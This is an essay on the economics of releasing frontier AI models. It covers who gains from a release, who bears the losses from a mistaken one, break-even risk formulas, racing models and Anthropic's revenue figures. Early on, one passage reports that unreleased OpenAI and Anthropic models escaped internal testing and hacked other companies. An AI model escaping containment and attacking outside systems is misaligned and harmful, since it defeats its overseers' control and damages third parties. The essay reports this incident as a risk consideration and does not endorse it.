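# Who Gains When an AI Model Is Released, and Who Pays When the Decision Is Wrong

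## The two claims and the two errors behind them

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models, and each company decides, sometimes under government pressure, when a new one is ready to release to people outside the company. Companies base this decision on tests, which can be wrong. A company may release a model that passed its tests but helps someone build a weapon, or it may hold back a harmless model out of caution. Arguments about how careful companies should be are therefore often about who is harmed by each kind of mistake.

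Suppose a company has trained a model that is unusually good at biology, and drug researchers want it. The company's testers can't yet rule out that the model would also guide a person with little training through making a dangerous virus. The model either would or wouldn't do this, and the company can release it now or hold it back, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | The company releases the model | The company withholds the model |
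|---|---|---|
| **The model is safe** | Good release: the company earns revenue, researchers get a better tool, and some patients get a drug sooner | False alarm: those gains come late or never |
| **The model is dangerous** | Miss: somebody uses the model to start an outbreak | Good catch: no outbreak, and the company earns nothing on what it spent |

A miss occurs when a developer releases a model it judged safe enough and the model turns out to be dangerous. A false alarm occurs when a developer withholds, delays or withdraws a model that would have been safe. Better tests can reduce both errors, but with the tests a company already has, a stricter bar means fewer misses and more false alarms.

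Withholding a model, as in the right-hand column, is less safe than it looks because the model can still do damage from inside the company, where staff test and use it. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* recounts that in the summer of 2026, unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from internal testing and hacked other companies. Withholding protects the public only as far as the company can contain the model, so the "good catch" in the table depends on that containment.

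### Costs to whom?

The classic answer to how much evidence of safety a company should want before releasing a model comes from the philosopher Richard Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Rudner argued that evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis, so whoever accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. His examples were a drug that might contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient and a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. Anyone sensible would want far more certainty about the drug. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept hypotheses at all, because they can report a probability and leave the decision to others. But those others then have to make the same judgment, and someone at an AI company still has to decide whether to release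 the model.

Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), extended Rudner's argument to earlier stages of research. Inductive risk is the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, and Douglas argued that scientists run it long before they reach a conclusion. In research on whether dioxin causes cancer, pathologists who looked at the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting borderline slides as malignant makes needless regulation more likely, at industry's expense, while counting them as benign makes it more likely that the public stays exposed. An AI tester who has to decide whether a vague answer about a virus counts as dangerous help is in much the same position. Rudner had treated the seriousness of a mistake as a single quantity, but in the dioxin case the two mistakes harm different people. A company that counts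 only its own losses and a health ministry that counts everyone's could read the same test results, both apply Rudner's argument correctly, and still require different levels of evidence.

Economists use the word "incidence" for who ends up with a gain or a loss, as opposed to who first receives or causes it. For example, a shop hands the cigarette tax to the government, but smokers pay most of it through higher prices. With the biology model, subscription money goes first to the developer, which passes part of it on to its staff and chip suppliers. The researchers' gain passes on to patients. An outbreak begins with one attacker, but the losses fall on the sick, their employers, their insurers and taxpayers.

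An outsider is anyone who doesn't own, work for or supply the developer. The drug researchers are outsiders who use the model (customers), and the patients are outsiders who don't (bystanders). The distinction between insiders and outsiders is slightly blurred. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, raising over $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). A pensioner whose fund bought some of those shares could be an owner and also a customer and a potential victim.

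Even a safe release leaves some people worse off. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives the example of households in Ohio whose utility told them to expect a $27 rise in their electricity bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centers. This is an externality, a gain or loss that falls on people who took no part in a transaction and isn't reflected in its price. The gain from a safe release therefore has to be net of such losses.

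### The claim and the counterclaim

The developer's gain share is the fraction it receives of the total gain from a safe release, and its loss share is the fraction it bears of the total loss from a miss.

The claim is that the developer's share of the gains is larger than its share of the losses. People who make this claim usually say the rest of the losses fall on bystanders, poorer countries and future generations.

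The counterclaim is that outsiders bear more than half of the harm from a false alarm, such as delayed medicines and lost income.

Both claims can be true, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a safe release of the biology model is worth $10 billion, with $2 billion going to the developer (its owners, staff and suppliers together) and $8 billion to outsiders. Suppose also that a miss would cost $100 billion, of which the developer would bear $5 billion. The developer would then get 20 percent of the gain but bear only 5 percent of the loss, so the claim holds. A false alarm that kept the model off the market permanently would forfeit the $10 billion, including the $8 billion that would have gone to outsiders, so the counterclaim holds too. The real shares still need to be measured.

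The two claims do conflict if the first is strengthened, as it easily is, to say that developers take *most* of the gain. If a false alarm cancels the gains of a safe release, a developer that would have received more than half of those gains also bears more than half of the loss. Somebody who believes that developers keep nearly everything should therefore expect needless delay to hurt developers most, and should worry less about its effect on the public. The losses from a delay may also be divided differently from the gains of a release. Customers may move to a rival's model during the delay, so that the developer loses a sale but its customers lose little. The counterclaim can therefore fail even where outsiders would have taken most of the gain.

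### Three readings of "gain most"

Whether outsiders gain "most" depends on the measure. In the invented case, they do if the measure is the total, $8 billion against $2 billion.

Outsiders gain more in total, but insiders gain more per person. If 20,000 people own, work for or supply the developer and 100 million outsiders benefit, the insiders gain an average of $100,000 each and the outsiders $80.

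Another measure is each side's gain relative to its own potential loss. The developer gains 40 cents for every dollar it would lose in a miss, while outsiders gain about 8 cents for every dollar they would lose. By this measure, the developer again gains more, by a factor of nearly five.

Which reading matters depends on the question. Totals are needed to judge whether a release does more good than harm. Judging whether the division is fair requires looking at individuals, and averages can mislead here. A patient saved by a drug that came in time has gained more than almost any shareholder, while most of the 100 million would barely notice the model's absence. The comparison of gain with possible loss is the useful one for predicting what a developer will do, because it determines the developer's break-even risk, the probability of danger at which its expected gain from release equals its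 expected loss.

### Who makes each claim

A coalition made the claim publicly in *The MisAnthropic Statement*, released on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. The signatories range from AI safety researchers to people who want AI built as fast as possible, and include Oliver Hart, a Nobel laureate in economics. They accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and call this a "reckless attempt to amass power".

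That is a charge of recklessness and ambition, without an account of who would gain and who would lose. One signatory, Max Tegmark, gave that account in the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), where he wrote of AI companies "endangering everyone to enrich themselves". He also told would-be investors to consider whether the return was worth risking the lives of people they love. That warning would make little sense if none of the loss could reach investors, and "everyone" includes shareholders. The claim still holds, but only because it is about how the loss is divided. A developer's people could die in a catastrophe and still account for a tiny fraction of the deaths.

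Economists reach the claim through the idea of an externality. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, did so in a lecture, the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026). He said that firms and states capture "much of the upside" of a frontier technology and "bear only a fraction of the downside". Future people, who have the most to lose from extinction, cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue. "Much" is a better word here than "most" because it leaves open the possibility that outsiders get the larger share of the upside.

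*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) adds an explanation of why a firm might not check an AI system's work. Checking can cost more than the firm has budgeted for it. If the firm also expects its own losses from a failure to be smaller than the cost of checking, it will rationally skip the check, and the wider economy will bear any further damage from a failure. Unlike smoke from a factory, this damage is hidden at first. The paper's example is software that passes every functional test but contains a flaw that nobody sees until something triggers it.

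*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) also expresses the gap between private and social loss algebraically, in a model of firms that adopt AI and risk a security breach. If a breach has probability *p* and would cause the firm a loss of *L*, the firm's expected loss is *p* × *L*. Society's expected loss is (1 + *e*) × *p* × *L*, where *e* is the harm to outsiders for each dollar of harm to the firm. The firm's loss share is then 1/(1 + *e*), so the 5 percent in the invented case corresponds to an *e* of 19. The paper finds the social optimum by subtracting the outsiders' part of the loss from the firm's profit, and concludes that firms deploy at least as much AI as would be best for society.

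That conclusion doesn't carry over directly to developers, because the calculation behind it subtracts outsiders' losses but doesn't add their gains, so an externality can only count against deployment. The counterclaim is, in effect, that these gains are large. If they are, a developer that considers only its own gains and losses might release too little, and the direction of the error depends on whether outsiders' gains or losses are larger.

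Some economists doubt that the concept of an externality fits the worst cases. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a catastrophe that hits every competing developer alike, whereas the usual externality falls entirely on a third party. The developers in the model race anyway. If that is correct, unequal shares of the gains and losses are one of several reasons developers rush.

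The counterclaim comes mostly from people who build AI or invest in it. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm backs AI companies, states it most bluntly. He wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, which he likened to murder. In his argument, the people who die are patients rather than shareholders. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, makes a milder argument in a Politico interview relayed by Slashdot's *Sam Altman* (2026). He says society should accept some harm from AI in return for its broader benefits and wide public access. The counterclaim follows from his argument only if a given delay keeps those benefits from the public.

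Not all developers oppose delay. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Days later the head of Nvidia, which sells the industry its chips, gave the opposite advice: "Run as fast as you can." Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) describes the exchange.

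Nearly all of these speakers have a stake in the answer. Nvidia sells more chips if development speeds up. The signatories against Anthropic include Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded a competitor, xAI. Occasionally someone speaks against his own interest. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, was resigning because he thought his employer and OpenAI cared more about beating rivals than about safety. His willingness to give up the job is good evidence that he is sincere, though he could still be mistaken.

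When someone stands to gain from a claim, that is a reason to look for evidence from people who don't. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, does this with the suspicion that AI companies talk up the risk of catastrophe to raise their share prices. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation, in which over half saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. The survey is strong evidence that the companies didn't invent the danger, but weaker evidence that the danger is real, since disinterested experts can also be wrong. Likewise, an executive who says that delaying a model hurts patients may still be right, even though he stands to profit from avoiding the delay. Whether delay hurts patients depends on how quickly the model leads to treatments and who can get them.

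## How unequal shares change the risk a developer will accept

Suppose that after testing, there is still a probability *p* that a developer's new model is dangerous. If the model is safe, releasing it is worth *B* to society, net of side effects. If it is dangerous, releasing it causes society a loss of *L*. Both amounts are relative to withholding the model, so money already spent on training doesn't count.

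On average, release does society more good than harm if the gain, weighted by its probability, exceeds the loss, weighted by its own:

(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *L*

Society breaks even where the two sides are equal. Dividing both by (1 − *p*) and by *L* gives

*p* / (1 − *p*) = *B* / *L*

The left-hand side is the odds that the model is dangerous. If a safe model is worth $100 billion and a dangerous one would cost $10 trillion, *B*/*L* is 1/100. Society therefore breaks even at odds of 1 to 100, a probability of just under 1 percent.

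The developer receives only its gain share *b* of the gain and bears only its loss share *k* of the loss. It compares (1 − *p*) × *b* × *B* with *p* × *k* × *L*, and the same division gives

*p* / (1 − *p*) = (*b* / *k*) × (*B* / *L*)

The developer's break-even odds are society's odds multiplied by *b*/*k*. Here are three invented pairs of shares, with the same $100 billion and $10 trillion at stake.

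| Gain share | Loss share | Developer's gain if safe | Developer's loss if dangerous | Developer's break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | $5 billion | $100 billion | about 4.8% |
| 2.2% | 1% | $2.2 billion | $100 billion | about 2.2% |
| 5% | 10% | $5 billion | $1 trillion | about 0.5% |

In the top row, the developer is too permissive. At a 3 percent risk, it expects to make nearly $2 billion from release, while the expected loss to society as a whole is about $200 billion. In the bottom row, the developer is too cautious. At a 0.7 percent risk, it withholds the model because it expects to lose $2 billion from release, even though society's expected gain is $29 billion.

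The developer receives at most 5 percent of the gain in all three rows, so a small gain share doesn't show which way it will err. Cutting that share from 5 to 2.2 percent makes the developer more careful, but it is still too permissive because its loss share is even smaller. A developer with 5 percent of both the gain and the loss would apply exactly society's limit out of self-interest, even though other people received 95 percent of the gain. The claim that developers take *most* of the gain is therefore stronger than it needs to be, because a developer errs towards release whenever its gain share, *b*, exceeds its loss share, *k*, however small both are.

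The developer's share of the loss can also shrink as the catastrophe grows. If a developer can't lose more than $100 billion, raising the cost of a catastrophe from $10 trillion to $100 trillion lowers society's risk limit to 0.1 percent but leaves the developer's at 4.8 percent.

The break-even risk for society as a whole also obscures differences between people. In the top row, outsiders taken together break even at about 0.95 percent, almost the same as society, because they hold nearly all of both the gain and the loss. But a bystander who would get nothing from the model and could die in the outbreak has a break-even risk of zero. The formula adds up dollars regardless of who gains or loses them. It also treats a 1 percent chance of losing $10 trillion as no worse than the certain loss of $100 billion, and many people would disagree.

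### When a release can't be undone and waiting teaches something

So far the developer has had to choose between releasing now and never releasing. In practice it can wait and learn more, and waiting is most valuable when a mistake can't be undone. If a company could withdraw the biology model in time to prevent 90 percent of the damage, *L* would fall to $1 trillion and society could accept a risk of about 9 percent. But the company can't recall copies that users have downloaded, and withdrawing a model doesn't end an outbreak that has already started.

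Waiting can be right even when the risk is below society's limit. Suppose the risk is 0.8 percent, and more testing would catch nine dangerous models in ten without ever flagging a safe one. Testing would then cut society's expected loss from $80 billion to $8 billion, which would justify a delay that used up as much as 73 percent of the gain from a safe model. The developer in the top row would save only $720 million, so it would accept a delay that used up at most about 15 percent of its gain. The share society would give up is five times the developer's, which is *b*/*k* again. If customers leave for a rival in the meantime, the developer bears more than its usual share of the cost of delay and will accept even less of it.

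Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, worked out how fast a whole economy should adopt a technology under these conditions. Each sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster but may have disastrous uses nobody has seen yet. If a disaster comes, the sectors that have switched suffer damage in proportion to the new technology's capability at that point, and some can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it a little less likely that one is coming. In the paper's numerical example, the probability starts at 20 percent, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without one, the probability falls to about 8 percent by Bayes' rule.

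In this model, it's best to adopt the new technology slowly, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage. In the example, half the adopting sectors are stuck with the technology after a disaster, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, against 2 percent for the old, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it improves by 3.8 percent a year, adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster improvement calls for slower adoption because a technology that improves faster does more damage if it goes wrong, and because a short delay matters less when most of the benefit lies far in the future.

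Acemoglu and Lensman then let private firms decide, and these firms keep everything they produce but count only part of the damage. The firms follow the same rule as society but use a smaller figure for damage, so they switch too early. In the paper's illustration, a firm counts the square root of the social damage, so it counts 2 where society would count 4. Solving the equations with these figures shows that firms complete adoption about 12 years too early in the slower case and nearly 20 years too early in the faster one.

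Firms in that sector keep 100 percent of the gain and bear 50 percent of the damage, so the model's assumptions already imply that they will adopt too quickly. A firm that keeps the whole gain can't be too cautious unless it bears more than the whole loss. If firms kept only a fraction *b* of what either technology produced and bore a fraction *k* of the damage, they would act as though the damage were *k*/*b* times its true size, and with *k* above *b* they would adopt too slowly. The model is good evidence that permanent damage justifies patience, but much weaker evidence that AI developers are too hasty, especially since its firms adopt a technology and so correspond to a developer's customers.

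The model's weakest assumption is that society learns about the danger simply as time passes, at the same rate whether one sector has adopted the technology or all of them have. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this by arguing that people can often recognise misuse before a technology is widespread, but they concede that people might learn more from early use. If people can learn only by using the technology, society loses income by waiting and learns nothing. Developers often make this argument. Sam Altman has argued that the only proper way to deal with AI's risks is to "ship product and learn".

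### When the developer and the regulator disagree about the danger

The formula uses the same probability of danger, *p*, for everyone. Suppose that a developer has equal shares of gain and loss but puts the odds of danger at half what a regulator does. It will release a model that the regulator gives up to a 2 in 100 chance of being dangerous, which is twice society's limit. Optimism also multiplies the effect of unequal shares. With the shares in the top row of the table, the same optimism raises the developer's limit from 4.8 percent to about 9 percent by the regulator's estimate.

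The quotation from Altman appears in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), which models both disagreement between a developer and society about an AI system's harm and learning about that harm through a trial. In the model, one developer sells an AI system to identical households over two periods. In the first, it can sell to everybody or run a trial with a few households, and a larger trial is more likely to reveal how harmful the system is. In the second, it decides whether to sell to everybody or withdraw the system. Each additional user does some harm to every household, and the developer is at least as optimistic about that harm as society is.

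Without intervention, this developer accepts far too much risk. It has no competitors and charges each household the most that household would pay, so its gain share is 100 percent. It suffers at most what a single household suffers, so with a million households its loss share is about one in a million. It will therefore tolerate about a million times as much expected harm as would be best for society. Here too, the assumptions about shares rule out excessive caution. The model's contribution is its account of which remedies work.

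Economists' usual remedy is a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm a firm does to others. The government could collect it after the harm has happened. That would raise the developer's share of the losses to match its share of the gains, and if the developer and society agreed about the danger, the developer would make the choices that are best for society. But a developer makes its decisions based on the tax it expects to pay. If it is sure its system is harmless, it expects to pay nothing, so the tax doesn't change what it does.

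The government could instead charge the developer in advance for the *expected* harm, using the government's own estimate. The developer's optimism about harm to other people then no longer affects the final release, because the charge is the same whatever the developer believes. A small error remains because the developer is still optimistic about the harm it would suffer itself, which is one household's share.

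The tax doesn't work at the trial stage. An optimistic developer expects good results that will let it sell to everyone, so it values a trial more than society does and wants too many people in it. To correct this, the government would have to base each developer's tax on its private beliefs. The government can't observe those beliefs, and asking doesn't help, because developers who claimed to be pessimistic would pay less. A single tax rate can only be right on average, so some trials are too large and others are too small.

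Guerreiro and colleagues' solution is to regulate the number of users directly, in two stages:

1. The regulator compares the expected harm with the benefit to users. If the harm is small enough, it allows full release. Otherwise it sets a maximum size for the trial, which is larger when the trial is likely to be informative and smaller when each extra participant adds a lot of expected harm.
2. Once the results are public, the regulator either approves sale to everybody or orders the developer to withdraw the system.

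The regulator doesn't need to know what any developer believes, because every developer in the model, optimistic or pessimistic, wants a trial at least as large as the permitted one and so uses the full allowance. If the first release can't be reversed, a trial has no value, and the policy becomes a single decision to permit or forbid, much like society's break-even condition above.

Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a trial can reveal a danger without setting it off, and this is the assumption that fits frontier AI worst. Harm in their economic model grows with the number of users, so a small trial does a small amount of harm and shows what a full release would do. But a single user could start an outbreak. If the first thousand users of the biology model include someone who wants to do so, the trial itself may be the catastrophe. If they don't, the trial goes well but reveals very little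 about the danger. Experts hired to attack an AI model can find some dangers of this kind before the trial, but Guerreiro and colleagues leave out such testing to keep their analysis simple.

The policy also depends on the regulator estimating the danger correctly. The model uses the regulator's beliefs to evaluate every outcome, so if the regulator overestimates the danger, its policy will cause false alarms that the model still counts as the best available result.

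### When a competitor would release anyway

The calculations so far assume that withholding the model prevents the catastrophe. Suppose there's a 90 percent chance that a rival will release an equally dangerous model whatever the developer does. Withholding then prevents only a tenth of the expected loss, so the loss that the developer in the top row could avoid falls from $100 billion to $10 billion. If it still earns $5 billion by selling the model, its break-even risk rises from 4.8 to 33 percent.

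Society's limit stays at about 1 percent because the rival would have supplied most of the benefits and most of the danger, so *B* and *L* shrink together. The developer's gain doesn't shrink with them, because much of it now comes from sales the rival would otherwise have made. Competition can make a developer with a tiny share of the gains accept risk as though its share were large.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models an extreme case, in which two developers race for a prize that goes almost entirely to the winner. Each expects the other to deploy, and a catastrophe caused by either would hit both. Each developer therefore faces the risk of catastrophe whether it deploys or waits, so that risk doesn't affect its choice. Making the catastrophe bigger doesn't slow the race, but it widens the range of cases in which both deploy even though each expects to be worse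 off as a result. The paper proposes placing liability only on the developer whose system did the damage, so that the potential loss counts against deploying. It also proposes making the winner share the prize, so that the developer who comes second loses less.

The argument so far assumes that the rival will go ahead regardless of what the developer does. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) drop that assumption in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where two firms watch each other's progress and can speed up or pause at any time. When the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of current safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. The firms race when this risk is low and keep frontier capabilities at a safe level when it is high, because racing is then no longer in their interest. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or restraint can sustain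 itself, so what each firm does depends on what it expects the other to do.

These firms don't care about the public and hold back only to protect their own future profits. Developers who bear a small share of the loss therefore won't necessarily be reckless, if that share is enough to put them out of business. But they wouldn't have this reason to hold back if the danger would devastate outsiders and the firms would survive it.

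In the model, restraint also depends on whether firms can see each other's capabilities. A firm that can hide its newest capabilities for a while can build a lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more tempting. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a strong case for openness about internal capabilities.

There is a little evidence on how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice was faster but built up risk for the player who made it. The experiment tested whether players' choices followed the size of the risk, their own attitude to risk or the state of the race. The main finding was that falling behind made players less careful, even though they could not push losses onto anyone else.

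A developer may rush because it wants to beat a rival and because other people bear part of the damage. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to measure each effect, using a model of the period in which AI goes from automating software engineering for AI research to surpassing human experts in every scientific field. In the model, three competing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If all three followed a single pace chosen purely for their joint benefit, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4 percent.

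Removing the contest closes over 90 percent of the gap between those two probabilities when each lab still counts only its own share of the shared danger. It closes less of the gap if each lab has first been made to count the danger to all of them. Averaged over the two orders of making these changes, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap, or 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75.

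These percentages are less reliable than they look. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and aren't estimates of real risk. Gan also assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into making models more capable, then sets the strength of the contest to produce that result. At that strength, impatience and the shared danger explain less than a tenth of the haste, and Gan attributes the rest to the contest. If real labs hurry partly because they think the danger is much smaller than 75 percent, some of the haste attributed to rivalry comes from disagreement about *p*.

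Each of Gan's labs ignores the other labs' losses. The calculation leaves out harm to the public and customers' gains, so the 69-month pace isn't the best one for society. But it shows how much slower the labs might choose to go for their own sakes if they could all be held to the same pace.

More competitors tend to increase the danger. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, an early formal model of an AI race, found that extra teams can have this effect, especially when winning depends more on taking risks than on skill. In Gan's model, too, each lab races harder as the number of labs grows. A lab that adopts the slower pace alone gets only part of the benefit, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. If every lab published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the common pace. In practice, labs publish late and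 leave things out, and publishing would also give their discoveries to foreign competitors.

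## How the value of a released model is divided

Suppose a drug company pays Anthropic $100 to have its model, Claude, search through research papers, and the results are worth $300 to the drug company. The drug company gains $200, and the other $100 goes to Anthropic, which spends most of it on computers and staff. The firm that rents out the computers pays for chips and electricity, and the chip maker has costs too. Each party gains only what it has left after costs, so adding up everyone's revenue would count the same $100 several times.

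The developer's share of the gain therefore depends on how much the developer has left and how much everyone else has left. Company accounts help measure the first amount, but the second hardly appears in any accounts, so economists have to estimate it.

### From the customer's payment to the shareholder

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, up from $1.38 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Most of this came from charging customers for the amount of data its models process, and a smaller part came from subscriptions (MarketWatch, *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge*, 2026). But the company spent about $103 for every $100 it took in, which left an operating loss of $567 million, compared with a profit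 of $974 million the quarter before.

Much of the money went to computing. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion, almost 30% of its revenue, on computers rented at short notice, which cost far more than computers booked years ahead. That premium goes to whoever has spare computers when they are scarce. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve (2026), finds that the AI boom has also raised the price of memory chips. Chip makers gain from this, while people who buy the chips for other purposes pay more. Anthropic has now committed to about $895 billion of future spending, nearly all on computing and infrastructure, including $121 billion for cloud services from Google, a direct competitor.

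Employees receive part of the rest, some of it in shares. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic made a profit of 15 percent of revenue, excluding stock-based pay and $2 billion of charges for matching employees' charitable donations. Stock-based pay is a cost to shareholders, and employees gain from it to the extent that they couldn't have earned as much elsewhere.

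The accounts also show a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but this is a poor measure of how the business is doing. Most of the loss was a gain to investors who held notes that Anthropic had issued and that could be converted into shares. The notes rose in value as the company did, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss to the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that cash flow over the same six months was positive, at $3.9 billion.

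Shareholders gain mainly through the share price. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each in its initial offering in November. On December 3 they were trading at $122.14, which valued the company at almost $2.2 trillion, according to ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026). Most of that gain is still unrealized. Existing holders sold fewer than 24 million of the 980 million shares sold in the offering, for about $2 billion (Anthropic, 2026).

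Some suppliers can profit from Anthropic both as a customer and as an investment. Companies that supply AI chips and related equipment arranged to invest $26 billion in Anthropic alongside the offering, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026).

### What innovators kept in the past

*Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) estimated how much of the benefit of new technology American innovators kept between 1948 and 2001. It counted as profit only what innovators earned beyond a normal, risk-adjusted return on their investment.

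Suppose a firm finds a way to make a $100 product for $80. If it captures 7 percent of the saving, Nordhaus's central estimate for the first year, it charges $81.40 and keeps $1.40, while its customers save $18.60. Nordhaus assumes that the firm's share then shrinks by 20 percent a year as competitors copy the method, patents expire and better products arrive. The share falls to about 2.6 percent after five years and below 1 percent after ten, while customers continue to save.

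To find the innovator's share of the whole gain, Nordhaus adds up both sides' gains over time. He assumes that the economy, and the saving with it, grows by 3 percent a year, and he discounts future profits by 10 percent a year. With growth *g*, discount rate *r* and erosion rate *λ*, the calculation comes to

share of total gain = initial share × (*r* − *g*) / (*r* − *g* + *λ*)

The fraction is 0.07/0.27, so innovators end up with about a quarter of their initial share. Nordhaus puts the result at 2.2 percent, with a range of 1.3 to 3.3 percent. His eight main estimates of the initial share average 8.3 percent, which gives 2.2 percent; an initial share of exactly 7 percent would give 1.8 percent.

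Nordhaus got these figures by comparing productivity growth with profit margins across American nonfarm business, rather than by following individual inventions. When productivity grew faster, margins rose only slightly, which implies that firms passed most of the improvement on to customers. He couldn't also estimate from these data how fast profits erode, so he based the 20 percent on how long owners keep renewing their patents.

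The 2.2 percent is an average over very different industries. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary of the study, contrasts weather forecasting, where nobody owns the new knowledge, with pharmaceuticals, where strong patents may let firms keep much of the gain. AI resembles both in some ways. Nordhaus expected innovators to keep little of the value of information because copying it costs almost nothing, and AI developers do copy each other's ideas. But running a frontier model requires expensive computing, so a competitor that knows how a model works still can't offer it for free.

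A more serious problem with applying the figure to a release decision is that it leaves out normal returns. If a developer spends $10 billion training a model and earns back the $10 billion plus a normal return, its profit by Nordhaus's measure is zero. But the training money is already spent when the developer decides whether to release the model, so withholding it would mean giving up all of that income. The gain share that matters for that decision could be many times 2.2 percent.

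### What users say AI is worth to them

Most people who use a chatbot pay nothing for it, so revenue shows little about what they gain. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, therefore asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month, starting the next morning, for a sum of money. Each person got one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The researchers used the share who accepted each amount to estimate how many users would require more. People who give up a paid tool also save the fee, so the sum they demand measures consumer surplus, the benefit beyond what they pay.

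After data cleaning, the survey had 1,491 respondents in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026, matched to the US population by age, gender and ethnicity. The average sum demanded rose from $98 to $124.50 a month. The median, which half of users would accept, rose from about $3 to about $11. Multiplying $124.50 by 12 months and 115 million users gives a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's update, *What is generative AI worth?*, raised the total to $183 billion in July 2026. The average value per user had fallen slightly since March, so the increase came from more users. An earlier estimate by three of the same researchers, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), was $97 billion for 2024.

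The gap between the average and the median shows that a minority of users account for most of the value. The published average and median are enough to reconstruct the curve the researchers fitted. On that curve, about 29 percent of users would refuse $100 to give up AI for a month, and they account for more than 90 percent of the total value. The total therefore depends heavily on how a few hundred people responded to large offers.

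The $500 cap lowers the estimate, because someone who would refuse even $5,000 is counted at $500. The fitted curve may raise it, because it implies that 17 or 18 percent of users would refuse $500, while only 12 percent of respondents did.

The answers are also hypothetical. Nobody lost access or received any money, and people may ask for more in a survey than in a real trade. Some evidence from behaviour suggests that the benefit is real. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) studied internet browsing on home devices between 2021 and 2024. It found that people who took up generative AI spent more time on leisure browsing and no less on productive tasks, as one would expect if AI were saving them time.

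The survey respondents may also not be typical users. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) used card payments to measure the share of American consumers who pay for AI from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI, which was 2.9 percent in April 2026. If a little over half of adults use AI, that is about 5 percent of users. In the Stanford sample, 25.5 percent said they had access to a paid subscription. Employers probably pay for some of these, but a gap that wide suggests that the online survey attracted keener users than average. Keen users value AI more, which probably makes the $172 billion estimate too high.

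Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare their total with $14.2 billion, a forecast of what consumers worldwide would spend on these tools in 2025. Even if all of that revenue were profit, developers would receive less than 8 percent of the two amounts combined. The survey's estimate would have to be twelve times too high for developers' share to equal consumers'.

But the $14.2 billion is out of date. Egan and colleagues cite an estimate that consumers supply about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. If that still held in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone was taking in nearly $14 billion a year from consumers. Even on the generous assumption that consumers now pay all developers $60 billion a year, developers would receive about a quarter of the combined amount, before costs. It therefore seems fairly safe to conclude that consumers keep most of the gain from their own use, though the exact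 share is uncertain.

### Business customers and what investors expect

The $14.2 billion also leaves out sales to businesses, which are the larger part of Anthropic's revenue. By September 2026, more than 1,900 customers had each spent at least $1 million with Anthropic over the past year. They presumably expect the models to be worth more than they cost, but the Stanford survey doesn't measure how much more. Nearly half of its respondents use AI at work, so it captures some of the benefit to employees, but not what their employers gain or any part of that gain passed on to customers through lower prices.

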